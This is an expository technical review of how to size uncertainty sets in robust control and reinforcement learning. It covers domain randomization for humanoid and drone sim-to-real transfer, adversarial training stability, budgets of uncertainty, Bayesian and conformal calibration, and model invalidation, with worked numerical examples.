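Theory only loosely describes how the loss grows with the variety of simulators. Fickinger and colleagues tighten an earlier bound on the lost reward for the case where the true system is one of M clearly different simulators and the policy can use its whole history. Their bound grows like M³ log(MH), where H is the number of steps in an episode, so doubling the number of simulators multiplies it by roughly eight. It depends only weakly on H because the policy can use its early observations to work out which simulator it is in.

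### Three ranges for a humanoid robot

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of ranges for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The last row of the table gives the root-mean-square error in forward velocity.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor friction, link mass and rotor inertia, relative to nominal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
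| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0–1.5 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.0 |
| Error in motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay (ms) | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–15 |
| Velocity error (m/s) | 0.3452 | 0.2013 | 0.2651 |

The error was 32 per cent higher with the wide ranges and 71 per cent higher with the narrow ranges than with the reference ranges. Sideways and turning performance hardly changed. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss from excessively wide ranges to conservative behaviour.

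These figures appear to come from simulation. The reference error of 0.2013 m/s also appears in a test with nominal parameters and a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, so the other two figures probably come from that test. The policies were trained in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and tested in another, MuJoCo. Simulators can calculate the same motion differently, especially when feet touch the ground, so even the "nominal" test probably contained some model error. That would explain why the narrow ranges did worst, since one would expect them to do best only if there were no model error.

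The difference between the reference and wide ranges may also be partly chance. In another nominal MuJoCo test with the same command, policies trained on the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 m/s, which was 0.38 m/s below the command. Their root-mean-square error was therefore at least 0.38 m/s, nearly twice the figure in the table. Cha and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but it may be because training runs with the same ranges produce very different results. If so, a difference of 0.06 m/s is weak evidence. The experiment also widened nearly all the ranges together, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

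Drone racing gives clearer evidence from hardware. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for two racing quadcopters, randomizing the drones' parameters by 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent around their measured values. The controllers trained without randomization failed on the real drones. Among the rest, those trained with more randomization were more robust but slower. A single controller trained to fly both drones was slightly slower than the controllers trained for just one.

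### Errors that no range includes

Making a range wider does not help if the real error has a different form. Suppose a body of mass m is heavier than the model assumes by Δ. Its motion under a force u follows (m + Δ)a = u, where a is its acceleration, and this rearranges to

ma = u − Δa.

The heavier body therefore moves like the nominal one with an extra force of −Δa. Randomizing the mass adds only forces proportional to acceleration, and randomizing the damping adds only forces proportional to velocity. A spring's force depends on position, so no range of masses and dampings, however wide, can reproduce it. Cha and colleagues derive the same result for a whole robot. Randomizing any parameter is equivalent to adding a torque at the joints, and the simulator's equations determine the form of that torque.

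Their alternative adds torques that a small neural network computes from the robot's state. The network is never trained. The simulator draws new random weights for it at the start of each episode, so the pattern of disturbance changes each time, with joint torques of up to 50 N·m and forces on the body of up to 80 N. Cha and colleagues compared this method with domain randomization over the reference ranges and with an earlier method that applies random forces unrelated to the robot's state. The table shows average speeds in MuJoCo for a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s, with three training runs per method.

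| Test | Domain randomization | Random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Joint damping and friction at the top of the training ranges | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Soft, rough ground and altered feet | all three fell within 6 s | two of three fell within 60 s | none fell; 0.47 m/s |

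On the real robot, all three methods performed about equally well on a laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then added 3 kg to each foot and extra batteries to the body, and had the robot walk on a gym mat 6 cm thick. All the policies trained with domain randomization fell, while some of those trained with random forces and all of those trained with random networks succeeded. They report these harder tests only for the reference ranges, so the results don't show whether the wide ranges would have helped.

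The extra variety from random networks did not reduce nominal performance. In the first MuJoCo test, the error in forward walking was 0.1337 m/s, compared with 0.2013 m/s for domain randomization. Errors in backward and sideways walking were also lower, while the turning error was slightly higher. But half of the simulated robots trained without added torques, which resembles Xu and Mannor's weighted sum with half the weight on nearly nominal conditions. Cha and colleagues describe this split only for the two methods that add forces, so it may explain part of the good nominal result.

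### Caution or failed training?

A slow policy may be the best one for its training distribution, in which case the engineer should narrow the range of variation. It may also be slow because training failed to find a better policy, and then the engineer should improve the training.

Comparing a policy with others on its training distribution can show whether training fell short. The optimal policy has, by definition, the highest average reward there, so if another policy with the same sensors does better, the first isn't optimal. Cha and colleagues made such a comparison on 2,048 simulated robots with parameters from the domain randomization ranges. The policy trained on those ranges completed 94.1 per cent of the episodes. The policy trained with random networks completed 99.7 per cent, although its training had randomized only the delay. The first policy's extra falls were therefore probably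 not part of a sensible compromise, but the comparison doesn't prove this, because training maximised a reward with many terms, not the completion rate. When the team widened the test ranges by about 10 per cent, the rates fell to 89.5 and 98.4 per cent.

A second check is to give the policy the true parameters during a simulated training run. If it does well with them and badly without them, the caution comes from the missing information. If it does badly either way, the cause is either the training method or a range that includes impossible tasks, such as lifting a load too heavy for the motors.

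Too much variation can prevent a policy from learning the basic skill. Cha and colleagues had to leave half of the simulated robots undisturbed for the policy to learn a proper gait. Lee recommends starting with easier conditions and adding harder ones as the policy improves, while keeping some of the earlier ones so that the policy does not forget them. If a policy trained this way matches the nominal policy on the nominal robot, the wide range of conditions was not the problem.

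### Adversaries that push too hard

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaces random disturbances with an adversary, a second policy trained to disrupt the robot. The adversary applies forces up to a set limit to a simulated robot, for example at its feet, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot policy.

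Pinto and colleagues tested the method on several simulated walking, swimming and balancing tasks. The resulting policies handled changes in mass and friction better than ordinary ones, and also earned more reward when no adversary was present. A moderate adversary can improve nominal performance, perhaps because it exposes the policy to states it would otherwise rarely visit.

A stronger adversary can make a passive policy optimal. The rail robot from the first section has a motor force of 60 newtons and a total mass of 12 kg when carrying a 2 kg box. It can guarantee an acceleration of 3.3 m/s² against an opposing force of up to 20 newtons, but none if that force can reach 60 newtons. If the reward also penalises energy use, the best worst-case policy is then to leave the motor off, which means the robot delivers no boxes even when the adversary is gone.

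A strong adversary can also make the training itself unstable. Suppose the robot's policy is a single number x, the adversary's is a number y, and the robot's cost is s·x·y, where s is the adversary's strength. The solution is x = y = 0. Each side in turn takes a step of size η along its own gradient:

- The robot changes x to x − ηs·y.
- The adversary changes y to y + ηs·x, using the new x.

If ηs is below 2, the pair circles the solution without reaching it, and if ηs is above 2, the swings grow without limit. With a step size of 0.5, for example, a strength of 1 causes endless cycling and a strength of 5 causes divergence. The right answer is x = 0 at both strengths, so the divergence is a failure of training, not excess caution. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found a similar problem in linear quadratic control, where alternating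 updates could easily destabilise the controlled system. An engineer who sees wild behaviour against a strong adversary can therefore try smaller steps before weakening the adversary.

### Earlier experiments on the shape of the set

Two older studies varied which models the uncertainty set contained. Newer work has improved on the learning algorithms they used, but the questions they raise about the set's shape still apply.

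*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) used only three models for each of nine simulated tasks. For the task of swinging a pendulum upright, the models had arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m. Training data came only from the nominal model. At each update, the robust algorithm calculated the next state under all three models and used the lowest of the three states' values. A "soft-robust" version used their average.

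The robust policies beat ordinary ones on unseen perturbations in all nine tasks. The soft-robust policies beat ordinary ones in eight, but did not outperform the robust ones. On the two tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues examined more closely, both the robust and soft-robust policies were competitive with the ordinary policy under the nominal model, so this amount of robustness did little harm there.

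Mankowitz and colleagues then replaced the 1.2 m arm with one of 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 m and tested arms of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m. Performance rose as the third arm came closer to the test lengths. A few models close to the real system can therefore be more useful than a set spaced evenly around the nominal model, but engineers have to know how the real system differs from the nominal one. In this experiment, every test arm was longer than the nominal arm, as were the other arms in the set. The researchers chose the smallest perturbation as the nominal model to highlight the strength of robust policies. When they moved the nominal model closer to the test conditions, the ordinary policy improved, though the robust one still did at least as well.

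Domain randomization over the same three models did much worse than both robust versions on the two tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to domain randomization only adding training data, whereas robust training uses an adversary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the soft-robust version also averages over the models instead of training against the worst case. The soft-robust version averages the predicted next states at each step, whereas domain randomization runs whole episodes in each model, so the two methods also learn from different experience.

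In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) varied the shape of the uncertainty set more directly. Their method subtracts a penalty from each estimated value, and the penalty grows with the sensitivity of future reward to errors in the model's parameters. This approximates planning for the worst case without searching for it. The shape of the set determines how the method combines the sensitivities to different parameters.

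They compared three shapes, which for two parameters are a circle, a diamond and an ellipse. The ellipse extends further along the parameters that affect future reward most, and the algorithm recalculates it as the policy learns. In their illustration, a particle slides towards a target and its sensitivities to two friction parameters are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. With a radius of 1, the largest loss in each set is:

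- Circle: √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.
- Diamond: the larger sensitivity, 0.8.
- Ellipse with half-widths of 0.8 and 0.6: √(0.8⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 0.73.

The ellipse therefore gives the smallest penalty, even though it is meant to concentrate on the most harmful errors. But it lies entirely inside the circle, so a fair comparison would need the best radius for each shape, as with coupled sets. Zhang and colleagues report that their method improved performance under perturbed conditions on simulated tasks and on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot.

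They measure performance by averaging a policy's reward over a range of values for one physical parameter, such as a pole's length. A cautious policy can score well on this average by earning more reward at the extremes, even if it earns less at the nominal value. An engineer who expects conditions close to nominal needs to see the reward at each value.

### Choosing the ranges

Several methods replace hand-picked ranges with automatic ones. Some use only simulation, while others compare the simulator with the real robot.

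| Method | How it sets the ranges | Real measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomization | Widens them while the policy keeps succeeding | None |
| DORAEMON | Finds the widest distribution that keeps a chosen success rate | None |
| SimOpt | Fits them to new trials on the robot, then retrains | Repeated trials |
| DROPO | Fits them to an existing dataset before training | Fixed dataset |

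OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The method varies each simulation parameter between a lower and an upper limit. Sometimes the simulator sets one parameter to one of its limits and measures how well the policy performs. The range widens at that limit if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does poorly. On the real hand, the policy solved 60 per cent of cubes that needed 15 face turns and 20 per cent of the hardest scrambles.

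DORAEMON, introduced in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), turns the same idea into an optimisation problem. It maximises the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, while keeping the success rate above a chosen level. The engineer must define success instead of picking a width. Suppose the walking robot succeeds by walking at 0.7 m/s or faster without falling, and the required success rate is 90 per cent. The widest even range centred on a grip of 1 is then 0.625 to 1.375. If success requires 0.9 m/s, the range shrinks to between 0.875 and 1.125, and neither range depends on the real floor's grip.

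Both methods therefore measure how much variation the policy can handle, which may be far more or far less than the actual model error. They limit the performance lost to wide ranges only as much as their definition of success requires. For example, a policy that walks at 0.7 m/s meets the first target even if the robot could safely walk at 1.0 m/s.

SimOpt, introduced by Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, trains a policy, runs it a few times on the robot, and adjusts the distribution until simulated runs resemble the real ones. It then repeats the process. This addresses the true model error, but Fickinger and colleagues note that repeated trials on hardware can be unsafe. DROPO, by Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2023), avoids repeated trials by using data collected beforehand. It fits the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution over the parameters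 by maximising the likelihood of the recorded transitions. According to Fickinger and colleagues, DROPO transferred better than uniform randomization and two earlier data-based methods on standard benchmarks.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this kind of fit converges to the true parameters as the data grow, and that its spread shrinks to zero. In the limit, the policy trains on a single, correct model, so it is no longer over-conservative. The proof assumes that the simulator can match the real system exactly for some choice of parameters, and that the data are sufficient to distinguish those parameters from all others.

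With limited data, the fitted spread can be too small. The likelihood treats each transition as having its own draw of the parameters, so the spread measures variation between transitions, not the engineer's uncertainty about one fixed value. Suppose 25 measurements each equal the true parameter plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the simulator models this noise correctly. The average of the measurements is typically wrong by about 0.1. But the fitted spread is zero unless the measurements scatter more than the noise would explain, and in about 59 per cent of datasets they do not. The policy then trains on one slightly wrong value, with no protection against the error. Engineers should therefore add a margin for estimation error when they use such a fit.

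Data from a cautious robot may not narrow the ranges. If the walking robot has never exceeded 0.5 m/s, it has not slipped on any floor with a grip above 0.5, and its records look the same whether the grip is 0.6 or 1.4. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then approaches a set of distributions that explain the data equally well, and no method can choose between them without new data. A few faster steps in a safety harness could narrow the ranges more than many hours of slow walking.

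When the simulator cannot reproduce the real system, the fit still converges to the distributions with the highest likelihood. These may be useful, but they cannot include an effect that the simulator leaves out. If the real robot has springy joints and the simulator has rigid ones, the fit may result in unusual damping or mass values that approximate the effect of the springs on the recorded motions but can fail on new ones.

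## Can the right size be worked out from data?

Engineers who fit a set to data have to add a margin for estimation error, which they can choose with a statistical rule. In the last section's example, the average of 25 measurements was typically wrong by about 0.1. An interval of 0.2 on either side of that average contains the true value with a probability of about 95 per cent, which is called its coverage. Coverage-based design extends this rule to uncertainty sets. The designer picks a coverage, often 90 or 95 per cent, and looks for the smallest radius that achieves it.

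If the uncertainty set is likely to contain the true system, the guaranteed cost is likely to be an upper limit on the realised cost, and the designer can calculate it without knowing the true system. Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, proves this for Markov decision processes whose random disturbances have an unknown distribution. The predicted cost of a nominal design may not be an upper limit. In one problem Ramani constructs, no finite number of samples makes it one with confidence above a certain level.

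Ramani also bounds the loss when a policy runs under a different distribution from the one that produced the samples. Part of this bound is statistical and typically vanishes as samples accumulate. The rest depends on the difference between the two distributions, and more samples from the old one do not reduce it. A radius calculated only from the number of samples therefore includes no allowance for a change in conditions.

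### When coverage needs too much data

Coverage takes a lot of data when the unknown is a whole probability distribution. For a Wasserstein set around N samples of a list of d numbers, with d above 4, the radius that Martin and Belgioioso derive shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) once N is large. Halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or 32 times as much in five dimensions and 1,024 times as much in ten. The nominal distribution puts all its weight on the samples, so the radius has to allow for the gaps between them if the set is to contain a smooth true distribution. These gaps are wide in ten dimensions, where an evenly spaced grid of 1,024 points in a cube with sides of length 1 has only two points along each side, half a unit apart.

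The formula for the radius also contains constants that depend on how quickly extreme disturbances become less likely as their size increases. The designer has to assume this rate, so even the coverage rule does not derive the radius from the data alone.

A set of distributions can leave out the true one and still lead to a good decision, as in the linear quadratic simulations of Martin and Belgioioso. A controller's expected cost there depends only on the covariance of the disturbances. The set may still contain a distribution with the same covariance as the true one, and every controller has the same expected cost under both. When the covariance is estimated from N samples, the error in each entry shrinks like N^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions.

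Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, turn this idea into a rule for choosing the radius. They require the set to contain at least one distribution under which the truly best decision is optimal. For any candidate decision, they find the smallest distance the nominal distribution must move to make that decision optimal. They then work out how this distance varies between datasets for the truly best decision, and use its 95 per cent quantile as the radius. For large samples and smooth costs, this radius is of order N^(−1/2).

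Suppose the decision is to guess ten independent quantities, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the loss is the squared error. The best guesses are the true means. The smallest change that gives the nominal distribution those means is to shift every sample by the same amount, so the distance between the nominal and shifted distributions is the error in the sample average. With 1,000 samples from a normal distribution, this distance exceeds 0.135 in 5 per cent of datasets. To contain the true distribution, the set would need a radius of nearly 2, because a new draw is typically that far from its nearest sample. Halving the smaller radius takes four times as much data, while halving the larger one takes 1,024 times as much.

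The smaller set supports the narrower claim that it probably contains a distribution that leads to the right decision. This does not by itself make the guaranteed cost an upper limit on the realised cost of every possible decision, so a designer who has to promise a maximum cost needs a separate proof.

### A budget for many small errors

When many separate errors add up, the designer can limit how many full-size errors to guard against at once. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) introduced this limit as a "budget of uncertainty". Suppose a lift carries 100 parcels and each recorded weight may be wrong by up to 1 kg. A designer who guards against every error at once has to reserve 100 kg of the lift's capacity. With a budget of Γ, the designer guards against only Γ full-size errors at once, so the reserve is Γ kg.

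If the errors are independent and symmetric, the probability that their total exceeds the budget Γ is at most exp(−Γ²/2n), where n is the number of errors. For n = 100 and a probability of 1 per cent, this gives a budget of about 30. Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, approximately the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds (Γ − 1)/√n, which lowers the budget to about 24. The budget can be well below n because errors partly cancel, but this reduces it much less when there are few errors. With 10 errors, the sharper bound gives a budget of about 8.

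A budget of 24 is nearly right if each weight is wrong by exactly 1 kg in a random direction, because the total error then exceeds 24 kg in 0.6 per cent of loads. If the errors are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1 kg, the chance is less than 1 in 50,000. The budget has to work for every symmetric distribution within these limits, so it is still over-conservative when errors are typically smaller than 1 kg.

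Correlation causes the opposite problem. The table assumes that each error has a standard deviation of 1 kg. It also assumes that the total is roughly normal, except in the last row, where the errors are either all +1 kg or all −1 kg.

| Correlation between any two errors | Chance that the total exceeds 24 kg | Reserve for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 23 kg |
| 0.01 | 4% | 33 kg |
| 0.1 | 23% | 77 kg |
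| 1 | 50% | 100 kg |

A correlation of 0.01 is barely noticeable between two parcels, but it doubles the variance of the total. Engineers should therefore check a budget against past totals as well as individual errors. If the correlation has a known cause, such as a scale that reads low all day, they can treat that cause as a separate uncertain quantity and use the budget for the remaining errors. If they corrected the scale before loading, they could return to the reserve of about 22 kg in the row for 0.1. In control problems, a wrong friction coefficient has the same effect as the faulty scale because it pushes the error in a related direction at every step.

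### Bayesian sets that are not confidence regions

Coverage-based sets for Markov decision processes produce solutions that Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, call "hopelessly conservative". A standard set contains every list of transition probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

√((2/n) × log(S × A × 2^S / δ)).

Here n is the number of observations of the state and action, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and 1 − δ is the coverage. Because of the term 2^S, the radius grows with the square root of the number of states. With 100 states, 10 actions, a coverage of 95 per cent and 1,000 observations of each action in each state, the radius is 0.40. The adversary can still redirect 20 per cent of the probability in every transition.

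Russel and Petrik point out that 95 per cent confidence in a policy's return does not require an uncertainty set that contains the true parameters with 95 per cent probability. Suppose ten unknown parameters each have an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the return depends on one known weighted sum of them, scaled so that its error also has a standard deviation of 1. To be 95 per cent sure of the return, the designer only needs to allow for an error of 1.64 in that sum. A ball that contains all ten parameters with 95 per cent probability has a radius of 4.28, which is 2.6 times as large. A ball with a radius of 1.64 contains the true parameters only about 1 per cent of the time, but the true return is still at least as good as the ball's worst case 95 per cent of the time.

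To use this idea, Russel and Petrik start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the designer believes before seeing data, and update it with the observed transitions. In their example, an action led to the first of three possible next states 3 times, the second 2 times and the third 5 times, and the prior treats all transition probabilities as equally likely. Suppose that the third state has a value of 1 and the others have none. The updated distribution gives a 90 per cent probability that the chance of reaching the third state is at least 0.29, so 0.29 is a safe estimate of the return. The standard confidence region guarantees only 0.03, even without its correction for the number of states and actions. The true chance of reaching the third state is 0.5.

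This shortcut requires the designer to know which next states are valuable. In a real problem their values depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the set. The algorithm therefore builds the set in rounds:

1. Start with one guess at the value of every state.
2. For each state and action, find the smallest set that gives a safe estimate under every list of values tried so far.
3. Solve the robust problem with these sets, which produces a new list of values.
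4. Stop if the sets are also safe for the new list. Otherwise, add it to the lists and return to step 2.

The algorithm may never stop by itself, so after 100 rounds the software switches to an ordinary Bayesian confidence region. Russel and Petrik prove that if the algorithm does stop by itself, then with the chosen probability the realised return is at least as high as the estimate. They do not prove that the estimate is close to the best possible one. The probability depends on the prior. In the example, the prior counts as much as three extra observations, which matters when there are only ten real ones.

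### Testing several sizes

A designer can also try several radii and keep the one that performs best on data not used in the design. In cross-validation, the designer splits the data into, say, five parts, builds a controller for each radius from four of them, and tests each controller on the fifth. The designer repeats this until every part has served once as the test, then chooses the radius with the lowest average cost, so the choice is based directly on realised cost.

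The average cost over test runs can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the nominal controller has a cost of 1 in ordinary runs but 41 in one run out of 1,000, when an unusual condition makes it fail. A cautious controller has a cost of 1.02 in every run. The nominal controller's true average is 1.04, so the cautious one is better. But there is an 82 per cent chance that the unusual condition never occurs in 200 test runs, and the nominal controller's measured cost is then 2 per cent lower. A designer can avoid this by running tests under that condition and weighting the results by how often it should occur. If nobody knows how often that is, the designer can still calculate the frequency above which the cautious controller is better, which here is one run in 2,000.

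The share of difficult conditions in the test can determine the right radius. The next table uses the scalar system with equal cost weights and a nominal value of a = 1.05. Some test runs use a = 1.45 instead, and each entry is the average cost of the controller for that radius.

| Share of runs with a = 1.45 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.4 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.69 | 1.72 | 1.78 | 2.07 | 0 |
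| 5% | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 2.10 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.12 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 2.16 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 3.39 | 2.80 | 2.53 | 2.42 | 0.4 |

If the test includes no shifted runs, it selects zero robustness, just as average performance did for the investment portfolio of Gotoh and colleagues. Adding shifted runs requires the designer to decide how large and how frequent the shifts should be, which is much the same judgement as choosing a radius. It is often easier, though, because engineers are more likely to know how often a robot carries a heavy load than what Wasserstein distance to allow for.

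Cross-validation also has a smaller bias towards caution. Each test controller uses only four fifths of the data, so its nominal model is less accurate than the final controller's. If the best radius shrinks like N^(−1/2), the selected radius will be about 12 per cent too large.

Test results for several radii are also noisy, so the lowest average is partly luck. Testing every controller on the same disturbances removes much of the noise from the comparison. The designer should then test the chosen controller on data that was not used to choose it.

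### Is the worst case plausible?

Control engineers use model invalidation to check whether recorded data contradict an uncertainty set. Smith and Doyle (1992) developed this test for robust control in *Model Validation*. The test is to look for a model in the set that, with disturbances within their assumed bound, reproduces the recorded inputs and outputs. If there is none, the set or the disturbance bound is too small. If there is one, the data don't contradict the set, but a later experiment still may.

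In one recording of the same scalar system, with a nominal a of 1.05 and no input, the state goes from 2 to 2.5. The nominal model predicts 2.1, which leaves 0.4 unexplained. A radius r and a disturbance bound w̄ can explain this difference only if 2r + w̄ is at least 0.4, so the data contradict a design with 0.1 for both. Either a radius of 0.2 with no disturbance or a disturbance bound of 0.4 with no model error would be enough.

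A recording from a larger state helps to separate model error from disturbances. Suppose the state also goes from 10 to 10.9. Without disturbances, a would have to be 1.25 in the first recording and 1.09 in the second, which is impossible if a is constant. The disturbance bound must now be at least 0.27, and a radius of 0.07 is enough at that bound. Engineers can therefore learn more from experiments in which model error and disturbances have different effects than from repeating one experiment many times.

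Model invalidation cannot show that a set is too large, because enlarging the set only adds possible explanations. Economists have a check that works in the other direction. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, calculate how easily someone could distinguish the worst-case model from the nominal one using the available data. The calculation has four steps:

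1. Find the worst-case model for the chosen radius.
2. Simulate many datasets from the nominal model, each as long as the real one, and count how often the worst-case model explains them better.
3. Simulate datasets from the worst-case model and count how often the nominal model explains them better.
4. Average the two error rates to get the detection error probability.

A result of 50 per cent means the data cannot distinguish the models at all. A result near zero means the data would almost certainly have revealed the worst-case model if it had been true, so preparing for it is hard to justify. Designers often choose the radius that gives 10 or 20 per cent.

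For the machine with a nominal breakdown probability of 1 per cent per step, the table shows how much this depends on the amount of data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler sets from the section on Markov decision processes.

| Radius | Worst-case breakdown probability | Detection error after 100 steps | Detection error after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 3% | below 0.1% |

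By this standard, a radius of 0.01 is plausible after 100 recorded steps, but 0.1 is not. After 1,000 steps, even 0.01 is too large. If the disturbances are normally distributed, a detection error of 10 per cent lets the adversary shift the mean disturbance by 2.56/√N standard deviations, where N is the number of observations. That is 0.26 for 100 observations and 0.13 for 400. The shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as does the radius of Blanchet, Kang and Murthy.

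The 10 per cent threshold is a convention. The method also compares only two models, so a model slightly milder than the worst case may remain plausible after the data have ruled out the worst case. More seriously, the data come from past conditions. A thousand steps recorded in summer give little information about a breakdown that happens only in frost, so a low detection error is not a reason to shrink the set for such risks.

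Designers can apply both checks to the same set. Model invalidation gives a lower limit on its size, and the detection error gives an upper limit. If no size passes both, they should look for a fault in the nominal model or in the shape of the set.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets a radius by ranking past errors. The designer takes a predictor trained on one part of the data, applies it to a separate calibration set and sorts the errors by size. With 99 calibration errors and a target of 90 per cent, the radius is the 90th smallest error. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it falls within the radius with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The designer does not have to assume a particular distribution or a good predictor, although a poor predictor leads to a larger radius.

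The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration data and the new case is equally likely. It also applies to the next outcome, not to the model behind it. With more data, a set for an unknown parameter can shrink to a point, but a conformal set cannot become smaller than the natural variation in the outcomes. Coverage is also averaged over all situations, so it could be 99 per cent on easy cases and 60 per cent on hard ones.

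An ordinary conformal set is a ball or box that ignores the decision. Chen and colleagues keep the coverage but let an algorithm learn the shape:

1. Train a predictor on one part of the data.
2. On another part, choose the directions of a polyhedron's faces to minimise the worst-case cost of the resulting decision. For every shape it tries, the algorithm sets the radius to the size that gives the target coverage on these data.
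3. Fix the shape and calculate the radius again on data that the algorithm has not used.
4. Choose the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over the final set.

Step 3 is necessary because an algorithm that searches many shapes can find one that fits its own data unusually well, and a radius calculated from those data would then be too small for new cases. Chen and colleagues recommend giving more data to step 2 than to step 3, because the error from learning the shape shrinks more slowly. But if step 3 gets too few data, the radius becomes unstable and coverage can fall below the target.

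They tested the method on records of buildings' heating and cooling loads, where the decision is how to divide a budget between heating and cooling control. They averaged the results over 80 random splits of the data, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. In the table, regret is the performance lost on the outcomes that occurred, and both costs are in units of 0.1.

| Set | Guaranteed cost | Regret | Area |
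|---|---|---|---|
| Box with equal widths | 3.86 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Box with separately calibrated widths | 2.79 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Ball | 3.39 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Polyhedron with the smallest area | 4.09 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Decision-aware polyhedron | 2.36 | 0.56 | 1.15 |

The decision-aware polyhedron has the largest area in the table, but its guaranteed cost is 39 per cent below that of the box with equal widths. Its regret is 47 per cent higher than that box's. The algorithm minimises guaranteed cost, which need not improve results on ordinary outcomes. The polyhedron improves on the ball in both measures. In two of three simulated problems, it had a lower guaranteed cost and higher regret than the box with equal widths. In the third, about how much stock to order, both were lower.

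Calibrating the widths of the box separately achieves about 70 per cent of the reduction in guaranteed cost, with lower regret than the polyhedron. It takes less than a hundredth of a second, while the polyhedron takes an average of 860 seconds, including an attempt at an exact solution. Engineers could reasonably try the box first.

Designers who do not want to set data aside can pay for reusing them with a larger radius. Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Which Directions Matter?*, build a set from a few error directions that an algorithm picks from a longer list. They give each sample a score that measures its size along the chosen directions, and use a high quantile of the scores as the radius. To make the guarantee hold for every possible choice of directions at once, they raise the quantile by

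η = √(log(2K/δ) / 2m),

where K is the number of possible choices, m is the number of independent samples and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Choosing up to 3 directions from 20 gives 1,351 possibilities. With δ = 0.05, a target of 90 per cent and 1,000 samples, the designer has to use the 97.4 per cent quantile. With fewer than 545 samples, η exceeds 10 per cent and the guarantee does not apply. Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues suggest split conformal calibration for smaller samples, which removes the extra margin but needs separate data.

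A radius can also vary with the situation. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to predict a larger radius when forecasts are less reliable. The network first learns to predict the 90 per cent quantile of the forecast error. Further training also rewards good decisions and penalises large radii.

Guo tested this on a portfolio of 20 shares over 515 trading days. The learned radius averaged 24.3, nearly a third smaller than the fixed radius of 35.4 chosen on validation data, but performance did not improve overall. The annual return was 26.3 per cent, slightly below the 27.5 per cent for the fixed radius, and the losses in the worst month were almost the same. The learned sets also covered only 75.5 per cent of outcomes instead of 90 per cent, and the method has no coverage guarantee. When Guo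 removed the quantile training, the radius collapsed, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6 per cent a year. The penalty on size therefore needs a strong opposing term. The test covered only one portfolio in one period, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works elsewhere.

Sometimes a set is large because its centre is wrong. Suppose the true outcome has a standard deviation of 2, but the forecasting model can only represent a standard deviation of 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the two normal distributions is about 0.8, so a set centred on the forecast needs at least that radius to contain the true distribution. Refitting the model to more data does not reduce this minimum, because the model cannot produce the true distribution.

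*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) presents a way to correct such errors without replacing the model. Zhou and colleagues calculate the forecast percentile of each past outcome in a calibration set. If 30 per cent of outcomes lie above the 90th percentile, instead of the expected 10 per cent, the forecast gives too little probability to high outcomes. They fit a curve to these discrepancies and use it to move every distribution in the ambiguity set, which corrects the set's centre and changes its shape. They then choose the radius and solve the robust problem as usual.

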